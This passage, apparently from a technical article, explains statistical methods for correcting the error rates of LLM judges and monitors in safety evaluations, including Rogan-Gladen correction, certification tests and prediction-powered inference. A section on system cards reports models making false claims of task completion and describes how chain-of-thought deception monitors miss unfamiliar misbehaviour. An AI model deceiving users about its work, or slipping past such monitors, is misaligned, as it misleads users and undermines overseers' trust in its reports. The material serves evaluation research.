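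These experiments mostly concern choices between two responses. When a judge labels one output at a time, response order can't affect the label, but the example verdicts in the prompt can still bias it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) asked a small Llama model whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, and changed only the four example verdicts between runs. Two people had labelled the 200 answers in one dataset, with a second language model settling their disagreements, and 87 answers (43.5%) were rejected. If a rejected answer is treated as a failure, the paper's counts give the following error rates.

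| Example verdicts in the prompt | Flagged rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 acceptable, 3 unacceptable | 42% | 62% | 27% |
| 2 of each, first set | 44.5% | 54% | 37% |
| 2 of each, second set | 45% | 62% | 32% |
| 3 acceptable, 1 unacceptable | 14% | 24% | 6% |

When most of its examples were acceptable, the judge missed 66 of the 87 failures, and the flagged rate was 29.5 percentage points too low. On a second dataset it was 19.5 points too low. Mostly unacceptable examples had no comparable effect in the other direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept, so acceptable examples strengthened this tendency while unacceptable ones could only offset it. They tested only one set of mostly acceptable examples, which also had a different mix of question types, but runs with a single example verdict gave results in the same direction.

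In the other rows, the judge's flagged rates are all within 2 points of the human figure, but a close total doesn't show that the individual labels are right. With the first balanced set, the judge mislabelled 82 of the 200 answers, and its total was close only because 40 missed failures nearly cancelled 42 false alarms. An evaluator who compared only the totals would think the judge was excellent.

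### Judges and their own model family

If a judge is lenient towards outputs from its own model family, its sensitivity will be lower for those outputs. This leniency is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better than the alternatives, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. One solution is to hold the answer fixed and compare the ranks that different judges give it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the other judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

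Other studies disagree about whether judges favour their own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own outputs, nine were biased against them, and three showed almost no bias. The evidence is also mixed for pass-or-fail verdicts, which are closest to the labelling of failures. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs on coding and health tasks, especially when they recognised the outputs as their own. But *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to report lower failure rates for models from their own families. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will favour models from its own family, or correct for such a bias without measuring it in that particular judge.

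### Why panels help less than expected

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

Judges tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. The beta-binomial model represents this by giving each output its own probability q that a judge will label it correctly. The values of q follow a beta distribution, and the judges vote independently once q is fixed. When most outputs are either very easy or very hard, the judges usually all get the label right or all get it wrong. The error correlation ρ ranges from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical votes).

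The probability that a majority of three judges is right is the average of 3q² − 2q³. With an average accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.5, the average of q² is 0.72 and the average of q³ is 0.672, so the majority is right 81.6% of the time, only 1.6 percentage points more than a single judge. Even a panel of unlimited size would reach only about 83%, because its majority is wrong whenever q is below one half.

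Real correlations can be higher than 0.5. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On the same dataset, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about 8 percentage points, while the beta-binomial model was off by less than 1.

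Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have different developers and training data, but they shared many errors. One judge labelled 54% of all responses correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are correct.

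An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid missing failures could flag an output if any judge flags it. With three judges that each catch 80% of failures, this rule would miss 0.8% of failures if the judges' errors were independent, and 8.8% if ρ = 0.5. That is still better than the 20% that one judge misses, and the extra false alarms do not invalidate an upper bound. But an evaluator who assumed independence would put the sensitivity at 99.2% when it was 91.2%.

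### Judges that abstain

Another remedy is to let a judge give a verdict only when it is confident, and leave the remaining outputs to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies this to judges that mark factual answers as true or false. The method measures confidence from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two verdicts. If confidence is too low, the method searches the web and runs the judge again with the results in the prompt. If confidence is still too low, the judge abstains.

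The researchers set the two confidence thresholds on a calibration set, using the Clopper-Pearson bound, so that with 95% confidence the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong does not exceed a chosen limit. Stricter limits leave fewer accepted verdicts. On one set of difficult questions, the researchers could accept 74% of the verdicts from a judge with 8 billion parameters when the limit was 20%, 4% when it was 10%, and none when it was 5%. Without the web search, they could have accepted only 5% at the 20% limit.

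The proof covers thresholds chosen in advance, but the researchers searched through many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that accepted the most verdicts. A pair can look safe by luck, and trying more pairs makes this more likely. Correcting for the search reduces the 74% to 30%. The main results omit this correction, but the average share of wrong verdicts still stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of model, judge and dataset. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with a second language model that had the reference answers. The guarantee also requires a new calibration if the task, the judge or the evaluated model changes.

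A judge can meet a limit on wrong verdicts and still miss every failure. If 1% of outputs are failures, a judge that confidently clears every output is wrong 1% of the time, which is within a 5% limit.

The guarantee can still support a bound on the failure rate, because the judge must have flagged each failure, wrongly cleared it or abstained on it. But with a 5% limit, up to 5% of the accepted outputs could be failures that the judge wrongly cleared. To support a claim of fewer than 0.3% failures, an evaluator would need a limit of about 0.3% and would have to pay people to label every output on which the judge abstained. In the main experiments, no judge could keep more than 21% of its verdicts even with a 5% limit.

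## Correcting a bound with estimated labeller error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a labeller errs can correct for it by solving the formula p = sθ + f(1 − θ) for the true failure rate:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and worked out the adjustment. If a model never failed, the labeller would still flag a share f of its outputs, so p − f is the excess that real failures cause. Each failure raises the chance of a flag from f to s, so dividing the excess by s − f (Youden's J) gives the share of failures.

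The formula is undefined when s equals f, because its denominator is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the flagged rate then carries no information about the true rate. Rogan and Gladen counted a procedure as a test only if it detected disease better than chance.

### Small errors in the false-positive rate

In practice, the evaluator has only estimates of s and f, and the result can be very sensitive to f, as it was for the *SARSteer* judge. Suppose a different judge flags 6% of outputs.

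| Sensitivity, s | False-positive rate, f | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 4% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 4% | 2.3% |

A change of one percentage point in f moves the estimate by 1.3 points, while a change of ten points in s moves it by less than half a point. An error in f shifts the estimate by about (1 − θ)/J times the size of the error, and an error in s shifts it by about θ/J times. When 2.6% of outputs are failures, an error in f therefore shifts the estimate about 37 times as much as an equal error in s.

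If f were 7%, the estimate would be negative, which would mean that either the estimate of f is too high for these outputs or the flagged rate is low by chance. Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as zero, but it is not evidence that the model never fails.

An evaluator needs about 1,500 outputs that a person has labelled as non-failures to estimate a false-positive rate of 4% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Calibration sets are often much smaller.

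### Three sources of uncertainty

Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator to model judges and add a confidence interval. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / J².

The first term is the uncertainty from the test sample, where n is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled. The second comes from estimating s on m₁ failures in the calibration set, and the third from estimating f on m₀ non-failures.

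The judge in the middle of the table's range has s = 80% and f = 4%. If the evaluator has 10,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 100 failures and 100 non-failures, the standard error of the 2.6% estimate is about 2.5 percentage points. About 98% of the variance comes from the third term. Judging a million more outputs would barely reduce the standard error, because it would shrink only the first term.

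Dividing by J² increases the variance much more when the judge is weak. It multiplies the variance by 1.7 at J = 0.76, the value here, by 4 at J = 0.5, and by 25 at J = 0.2.

### Which outputs to label

An equal split between failures and non-failures is a poor use of labels in this example, since f causes nearly all the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels when the judge is fairly accurate. For failures and non-failures, it becomes

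m₁/m₀ ≈ [p/(1 − p)] × √((1 − s)/f).

The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, such as ten outputs of each kind, to get rough values of s and f, then uses the rule to allocate the rest. With a flagged rate of 6%, the rule divides 200 labels into about 25 failures and 175 non-failures, which reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.9. The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the failure rate. The flagged rate overstates the failure rate here, but correcting this would hardly change the result, since a split of 10 and 190 also gives a standard error of 1.9 points.

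The calibration set can have a different share of failures from the test set because s and f are rates within each class. But the estimator assumes that s and f are the same in both sets, which is a strong assumption when an evaluator reuses their estimates for another model. Evaluators also cannot sort outputs by true class before labelling them. If they look for failures only among the outputs that the judge flagged, the calibration set will contain none of the failures that the judge missed, and the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

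### How well the intervals work

Lee and colleagues build their interval from the variance formula, after adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. The additions stop the formula from treating an error rate as certain when a small sample contains no errors. Their simulations used 1,000 test outputs, 200 calibration labels, and a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Over 10,000 repetitions at each setting, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected flagged rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

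They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often each of six models won. Over 100 random splits of the data, the intervals contained the win rate based on human votes between 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can be valid but of little use for certifying a low failure rate.

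The simulations used true rates in steps of five percentage points, so they did not test rates between 0% and 5%. Researchers who estimate how many people have antibodies to a disease have studied these low rates. The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on a bell-curve approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) compared several newer methods in simulations. Most worked well when 10% of people had the disease. At 5%, one common method, which repeatedly resamples the data, produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 90% of the time for some false-positive rates. At 0.4%, only the paper's exact method and one hybrid method performed satisfactorily.

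### A certification test

Evaluators often need only to decide whether a model's failure rate is below some limit, not to estimate the rate. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this that allows for errors in the estimates of s and f. Suppose the limit is 5%, and people have labelled 20 outputs as failures and 180 as non-failures. The judge flagged 18 of the failures and 9 of the non-failures, so the estimates of s and f are 90% and 5%. The judge has also labelled 10,000 further outputs of the model under test.

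The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, meaning that its true failure rate is at least 5%. The evaluator must reject this hypothesis to certify the model. The test is meant to limit an unsafe model's chance of certification to at most 5%.

The evaluator then translates the limit into a flagged rate. If exactly 5% of outputs were failures, the judge would flag

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 9.25%

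of them. An evaluator who forgot this step and compared the flagged rate directly with 5% would reject nearly every model, since this judge flags about 5% of the outputs of a model that never fails.

A flagged rate just below 9.25% could still come from an unsafe model, either by chance or because the estimates of s and f are wrong. The evaluator therefore lowers the cutoff by 1.645 standard errors, which is the margin that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. The standard error combines the same three sources of uncertainty as before, calculated for a model exactly at the limit:

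√(0.0925 × 0.9075/10,000 + 0.05² × 0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.95² × 0.05 × 0.95/180) ≈ 1.6%.

This gives a cutoff of 9.25% − 2.64%, or about 6.6%. The evaluator certifies the model if the judge flags fewer than 6.6% of the 10,000 outputs.

Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the cutoff gives a true failure rate of 1.9%, and a model with that rate would pass only about half the time. A model therefore needs a true rate well below the 5% limit to have a good chance of passing. Even a model that never failed would be refused nearly one time in ten, because the calibration set would sometimes give too low an estimate of the judge's false-positive rate.

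Most of this margin exists because the evaluator has only estimates of s and f. If the evaluator knew they were exactly 90% and 5%, the cutoff would be 8.8%, which corresponds to a true rate of 4.4%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap" and prove that, with enough judged outputs, the test with estimated error rates always passes fewer safe models than the test with known ones. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the cutoff in this example would correspond to a true rate of only about 1.9%. Narrowing the gap further would take more human labels, especially of non-failures.

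### When human labels alone do better

The evaluator could instead have used the same 200 human labels on a random sample of the model's own outputs, without the judge. An exact binomial test would certify the model if the sample contained at most four failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test about 95% of the time, but would pass the judge-based test only about 70% of the time, even though the judge labelled 10,000 outputs.

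A fixed number of human labels can be used either to measure the failure rate directly or to calibrate a judge, which then labels an unlimited number of outputs. Lee and colleagues compare these options and find that, if the judge is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, calibrating a judge gives a more precise estimate only when the true failure rate is within a certain range.

| Judge's accuracy on each class | Failure rates at which the judge helps |
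|---|---|
| 85% or lower | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

Their condition also implies that a judge that is better than chance helps only if its false-positive rate is lower than the model's true failure rate. Otherwise the uncertainty about false alarms outweighs everything gained from the extra outputs. The judge must also be sensitive enough.

Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this scale using Chatbot Arena data, and none was accurate enough to help. The stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closest. Accuracy also depends on the task. Even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

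The corresponding condition for the certification test also depends on the limit. The judge in the worked example would help if the limit were 25% and the model failed 15% of the time. But if the limit were 5% and the model failed 2% of the time, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.5%, a tenth of the example judge's rate.

These comparisons assume that people can label a fresh random sample from the model under test. If the evaluator already has a suitable calibration set, a judge-based test needs no new human labels, so it may be worth running even though it is less efficient.

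### Results on real data

Feng and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets with human labels. Two of them, Jigsaw Toxic Comment and Hate Speech Offensive, contain online posts. Small language models classified the posts, and each misclassification counted as a failure. The judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The third dataset, SafeRLHF, has safety labels for chatbot answers. For this dataset, they tested Alpaca-7B, an older open model, with Llama judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

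On the two sets of online posts, the tests kept the rate of false certification at the intended 5%. When the judge was accurate, the judge-based test certified considerably more of the safe models than the test using human labels alone. It also did relatively better when the model under test made more mistakes, as the theory predicts. With weaker judges or better models, it could do worse than the human-label test. On SafeRLHF, the judge again helped when its error rates were low.

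Prediction-powered inference, a rival method that uses human labels to correct the judge's average without estimating s and f separately, usually certified more of the safe models than Feng and colleagues' own test. They still defend estimating s and f because it shows what is wrong with a judge and helps an evaluator choose a better one. On Jigsaw, they found that combining several prompts gave the judge a higher sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate than either of two single prompts. They warn that an evaluator who compares judges this way must use separate data or correct for having tried several, since the chosen judge may otherwise look good partly by luck.

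### What holds in a small sample

Feng and colleagues prove that their method limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to 5% plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size. This is weaker than the claim in their abstract that the method "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control", which means that the chance is at most 5% at any sample size. The theorem gives no numerical value for the error term, so it does not establish a 5% limit for any particular calibration set.

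In the worked example, the approximation is conservative. If the true values of s and f are 90% and 5%, a model at the 5% limit has about a 3% chance of certification. For a different labeller, the approximation can make certification too likely. Suppose a word list catches 90% of failures and never raises a false alarm. It has a 12% chance of catching all 20 failures in the calibration set. The evaluator will then estimate its sensitivity as 100% and treat that estimate as certain, because the formula for the standard error contains s(1 − s), which is zero when s is 100%. A model at the 5% limit would have about an 11.5% chance of certification, more than twice the stated maximum.

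Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead. One simple way is to compute a separate bound for each quantity: an upper bound U on the flagged rate, a lower bound t on the sensitivity, and a lower bound h on the false-positive rate. If the chances of error for the three bounds add up to 5%, then with at least 95% confidence

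θ ≤ (U − h)/(t − h),

provided that U is below t. With h set to zero, this is the earlier bound U/t.

This bound is valid at any sample size but very conservative. In the worked example, dividing the 5% equally gives t ≈ 66% and h ≈ 2.2%. The evaluator could then certify the model only if the judge flagged at most about 4.9% of its outputs. Even a model that never failed would usually exceed that cutoff, because the judge would flag about 5% of its outputs by mistake.

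Better exact methods leave less of the 5% error allowance unused. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) studies test inversion, which keeps every possible true rate that a statistical test does not reject. The versions with a finite-sample guarantee always reached the stated coverage, but their intervals were longer on average than the approximate intervals. An evaluator who wants a guarantee that holds at the actual sample size has to accept a looser bound or pay for more labels.

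### Restricting the error rates

The uncertainty would be smaller if the evaluator could rule out some values of s and f. Feng and colleagues suggest doing this with prior knowledge, such as that a strong judge's sensitivity is above 80% on similar tasks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* develops this into a method called constrained maximum likelihood, which takes its limits on s and f from the calibration data.

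Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of θ, s and f that make the observed counts most probable. In the calibration set, for example, the probability that an output is a failure and the judge flags it is θs, and the probability that it is a failure and the judge misses it is θ(1 − s). In the larger set, which has only the judge's verdicts, the probability that an output is flagged is sθ + f(1 − θ). The method multiplies the probabilities of all the observations and searches for the values of θ, s and f that maximize this product.

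The paper constrains s and f to 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain each quantity with 75% probability given the data and a neutral starting assumption. For the calibration set in the worked example, the search would consider only sensitivities from about 78% to 94% and false-positive rates from about 3.7% to 7.4%. More human labels would narrow these ranges.

The restriction makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample. If the true s or f lies outside the limits, the restriction also biases the estimate. The paper measures success by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, this error was up to about 9% lower than with the best competing methods.

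Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating s and f separately in each group reduced the error further, by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. The reductions were largest when human labels were scarce. These percentages refer to squared error, so a 9% reduction makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller.

Accepting a little bias in exchange for less variance is sensible when the goal is the best single estimate. It is less suitable for a guarantee, because a confidence bound allows for random variation but not for bias. Suppose an estimate is half a percentage point too low on average and has a standard error of one point. A 95% upper bound that ignores the bias will hold only 87% of the time. If more data reduce the standard error to a quarter of a point but leave the bias unchanged, the bound will hold only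 36% of the time.

The paper proves that if an evaluator fixes s and f at slightly wrong values, this kind of bias remains however large the samples are. When failures are rare, nearly all of the bias comes from the error in f. With J at 0.8, fixing f 0.4 percentage points too high makes the estimate 0.5 percentage points too low.

Unlike fixed values, limits based on the calibration data adjust as human labels accumulate. But the theory does not cover them, partly because the method uses the same labels both to set the limits and to compute the estimate. An evaluator with reliable outside evidence about s and f could avoid this problem by using that evidence to set t and h in the bound above.

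### Correcting a rate in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model before release, is one of the few developer reports to give a monitor's error rates alongside the share of responses it flagged. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and flags signs of deception, such as a false claim to have completed a task. In conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking.

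To check the monitor, OpenAI used an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It estimated a recall of 84% and a precision of 81%. Recall is another name for sensitivity, so s is 84%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are deceptive, which is not enough to calculate f. The false-positive rate also depends on π, the share of deceptive conversations in the validation set:

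f = s × [(1 − precision)/precision] × [π/(1 − π)].

The card does not give π. The table shows the result of the Rogan-Gladen correction for several possible values.

| Deceptive share of the validation set | Implied f | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | Below zero |
| 50% | 19.7% | Below zero | Below zero |

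Validation sets often contain a far higher share of failures than real use does, because people would have to label a great many ordinary conversations to find enough failures. If half of OpenAI's set was deceptive, the monitor must raise false alarms much less often in ordinary conversations than in validation. It flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so apart from sampling error, its false-positive rate on them can't be higher than that.

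Another approach is to assume that the precision of 81% also holds in real use. For o3, that gives a corrected rate of 4.8% × 0.81/0.84, or 4.6%, and an implied f of about 1%. But if the monitor has the same s and f for both models, its precision must be lower for gpt-5-thinking, because fewer of that model's responses are deceptive and so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. The corrected rate for gpt-5-thinking would be 1.4%, and the precision would be about 55%. OpenAI's figures would then understate the improvement between the two models, because the flagged rate fell by 56% while the true rate would have fallen by 70%.

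None of these results is a confidence bound. The card does not give the size of the validation set, so a reader can't calculate how uncertain the recall and precision are.

Later system cards give less of the information needed for this correction. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real use, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. These are again the rates at which chain-of-thought monitors flagged deception, but the card's section on deception gives neither the monitors' precision nor their recall.

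The GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI published in April 2026, reports recall but not precision for a monitor of coding agents. The monitor grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It gave a grade of 3 in 0.01% of cases and never gave a 4. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts it had labelled as grade 3, and the monitor caught the behaviour in 97.6% of these runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a grade of 3 or higher 69% of the time.

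Twenty-one transcripts are too few to establish a sensitivity of 97.6%. Even if the monitor had caught all of them every time, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity would be only about 87%. But dividing a rate of 0.01% by 87% instead of 97.6% hardly changes the result. The larger uncertainty is about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. To simulate these, OpenAI removed the description of each known category from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor gave a 3 to less than half of the transcripts it had previously graded 3, although it still gave 95% of them at least a 2. If its sensitivity to new kinds of serious misbehaviour is below 50%, their true rate is more than twice the rate at which it correctly flags them.

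Without a false-positive rate, the 0.01% figure can't support a lower bound either, since one false alarm in every 10,000 harmless transcripts would produce it. False alarms may also distort comparisons between models. In the same card's results for ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in this category, possibly at different rates for the two models. If those rates differ, correcting both models' flagged rates with a single value of f would not remove all of the error.

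## Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction depends on s and f, and an evaluator who takes them from one set of outputs has to assume that they hold for another. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a random sample of the outputs under test, and the evaluator uses it to measure directly how far the judge's flagged rate is from the human failure rate, without needing s or f.

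*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for scientists who have a few measurements that are hard to collect and many predictions that are easy to generate. For averages, the method uses a formula that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. *AutoEval Done Right* applies the method to AI evaluation, including comparisons between chatbots.

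Let y be the human label for an output and v the judge's verdict, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The judge labels n outputs, and both the judge and people label a further m. The estimate is

(average of v over the n outputs) + (average of y − v over the m outputs).

The first part is the flagged rate and the second is the correction. If the judge flags 6% of the large set, and in the labelled set people find 3 fewer failures per 100 outputs than the judge does, the estimate is 3%. For the broken classifier that returns 0 for everything, the first part is zero and the correction is the failure rate found by people. The classifier still adds no information, but it no longer makes the model look safe because the estimate now equals that rate.

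### Why the judge's bias cancels

The first average has an expected value of p, the judge's flagged rate. The second has an expected value of θ − p, so the two expected values sum to θ whatever p is.

This argument doesn't use s or f, so it still holds if the judge favours its own model family or makes errors that depend on the content of the output. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) extends the argument to a labeller that knows the correct labels and chooses its scores to mislead. Such a labeller can force people to label more examples, but it can't bias the estimate.

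The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m,

where d is the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Judging more outputs shrinks the first term but not the second. With human labels alone, the variance would be θ(1 − θ)/m. When failures are rare, PPI in this form therefore improves on human labels only if the judge disagrees with people less often than the model fails.

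One of the method's three assumptions is that both sets come from the same distribution. The easiest way to ensure this is to draw a single random sample of outputs and choose at random which ones people will label. Labelling only outputs that users complained about, or outputs from an older version of the model, would violate the assumption. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that if an output's chance of being labelled depends on its true label, every method is biased, including using human labels alone. Unequal chances are acceptable if the evaluator sets them in advance and weights the results, so that an output with a one-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times.

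The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If they are wrong, it estimates the reference rate instead of θ. The evaluator must also choose the judge, including its prompt and threshold, without using the labels that will later be used to correct for its errors.

### Tuning the judge's weight

A poor judge can make the original estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the judge a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

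(human failure rate in the labelled set) + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled set).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Any value fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two flagged rates have the same expected value. The weight λ determines how far the evaluator adjusts the human figure when the labelled set contains a larger or smaller share of flagged outputs than the large set.

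The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(y, v) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(v)].

For yes-or-no labels, the covariance divided by the variance is simply the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among unflagged ones.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 6% of them. People label another 500 and find 15 failures. On those 500, the judge catches 10 of the failures, misses 5, and raises 20 false alarms. So 33.3% of the 30 flagged outputs are failures, compared with 1.1% of the 470 unflagged ones. Dividing the difference of 32.3 percentage points by 1 + 500/10,000 gives λ ≈ 0.31. The original method uses λ = 1, which counts each additional flag as a whole failure, although a flag raises the probability of failure by only about 32 percentage points.

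| Method | Estimate | 95% half-width | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0% | 1.5 points | 500 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 3.0% | 2.0 points | 280 |
| PPI with λ = 0.31 | 3.0% | 1.3 points | 620 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.0% | 3.1 points | 120 |

Using the judge is equivalent to discarding 220 of the 500 human labels when λ = 1, but to adding 120 with the best λ.

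The estimates are identical only because the judge flagged 6% of both sets. If it had flagged 7% of the large set, the labelled set would probably contain a slightly smaller share of failures than the large set. Human labels alone would still give an estimate of 3.0%, but the tuned method would give 3.3%, λ = 1 would give 4.0%, and Rogan-Gladen would give 4.6%.

### Comparison with the Rogan-Gladen estimator

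Rogan-Gladen does so badly in the table because it uses the labelled set only to estimate s and f. It does not use the failure count, 15 of 500 randomly chosen outputs, as direct evidence about θ. It then divides by J, which magnifies the remaining error.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the original PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, when they are equal. They also prove that no well-behaved method can improve on optimally tuned PPI for yes-or-no labels. A yes-or-no verdict does nothing more than sort outputs into two groups, flagged and unflagged. The best an evaluator can do is to take the human failure rate in each group and weight it by the size of the group, which judging many outputs measures precisely. In the example, this gives

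6% × 33.3% + 94% × 1.1% = 3.0%.

In large samples, tuned PPI and unconstrained maximum likelihood are both equivalent to this calculation. The result is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that PPI usually certified more safe models than their own test did.

Chen and colleagues simulated evaluations with 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. The judges were between 60% and 80% accurate on each class. When a judge was equally accurate on both classes, tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI with λ = 1. At 60% accuracy, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI. The intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate about as often as intended, or more often. The lowest true rate was 10%, so the simulations did not test the methods on rare failures.

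They also used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and each random split of the data kept human votes for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with λ = 1, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

The comparison omits intervals based on human votes alone. With about 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, the usual formula gives a 90% interval roughly 25 points wide. So the judges do not appear to have reduced the number of human votes needed in this experiment, although tuned PPI was much better than the other corrections. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, Youden's J was only about 0.14.

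Rogan-Gladen still has the advantage that its calibration set can have a different share of failures from the test set. To correct for that difference, PPI would need to know each output's chance of selection. An evaluator who has only an old calibration set and no budget for new labels can't use PPI.

### Grouping outputs and Bayesian intervals

Many judges give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and applying a single weight λ to the scores treats each extra point as the same increase in the failure rate. Stratified PPI groups the outputs by score and corrects each group separately. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) found in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* that this helps most when there are a few hundred human labels and the judge's scores do not rise in proportion to the human ones. In a simulation with a three-point scale, Chen and colleagues found that every corrected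 method remained valid as the relationship between the judge's scores and the human labels became less linear, but estimating the average human label separately for each judge score gave narrower intervals than tuned PPI.

Hofer and colleagues calculate their intervals by simulation. They start with a weak assumption about each unknown rate, update it with the data, draw 10,000 plausible values of every rate, and combine them into 10,000 plausible values of the answer. The middle 95% form the interval. For the original PPI formula, the results are almost identical to the classical intervals, but simulation lets an evaluator change the formula without deriving a new variance. For judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, Hofer and colleagues use a "chain rule estimate", which combines the failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs as in the calculation above. They report substantial improvements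 over the original formula. Its interval can't extend below zero, because it is built entirely from probabilities. Because the simulated intervals are Bayesian credible intervals, an evaluator who wants a confidence bound must still check how often they contain the true rate in repeated samples.

Grouping can also guide which outputs people label. In the worked example, only 30 of the 500 human labels went to flagged outputs, but uncertainty about that group accounts for more than half of the variance. If people instead labelled about 113 flagged and 387 unflagged outputs, the half-width would fall from 1.3 points to 1.1, matching the precision of about 920 random human labels without a judge. The evaluator would need a rough idea of the failure rate in each group beforehand. The result would also depend on about four missed failures among the unflagged outputs, which is too few for the usual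 interval to be reliable.

### The factor-of-two limit

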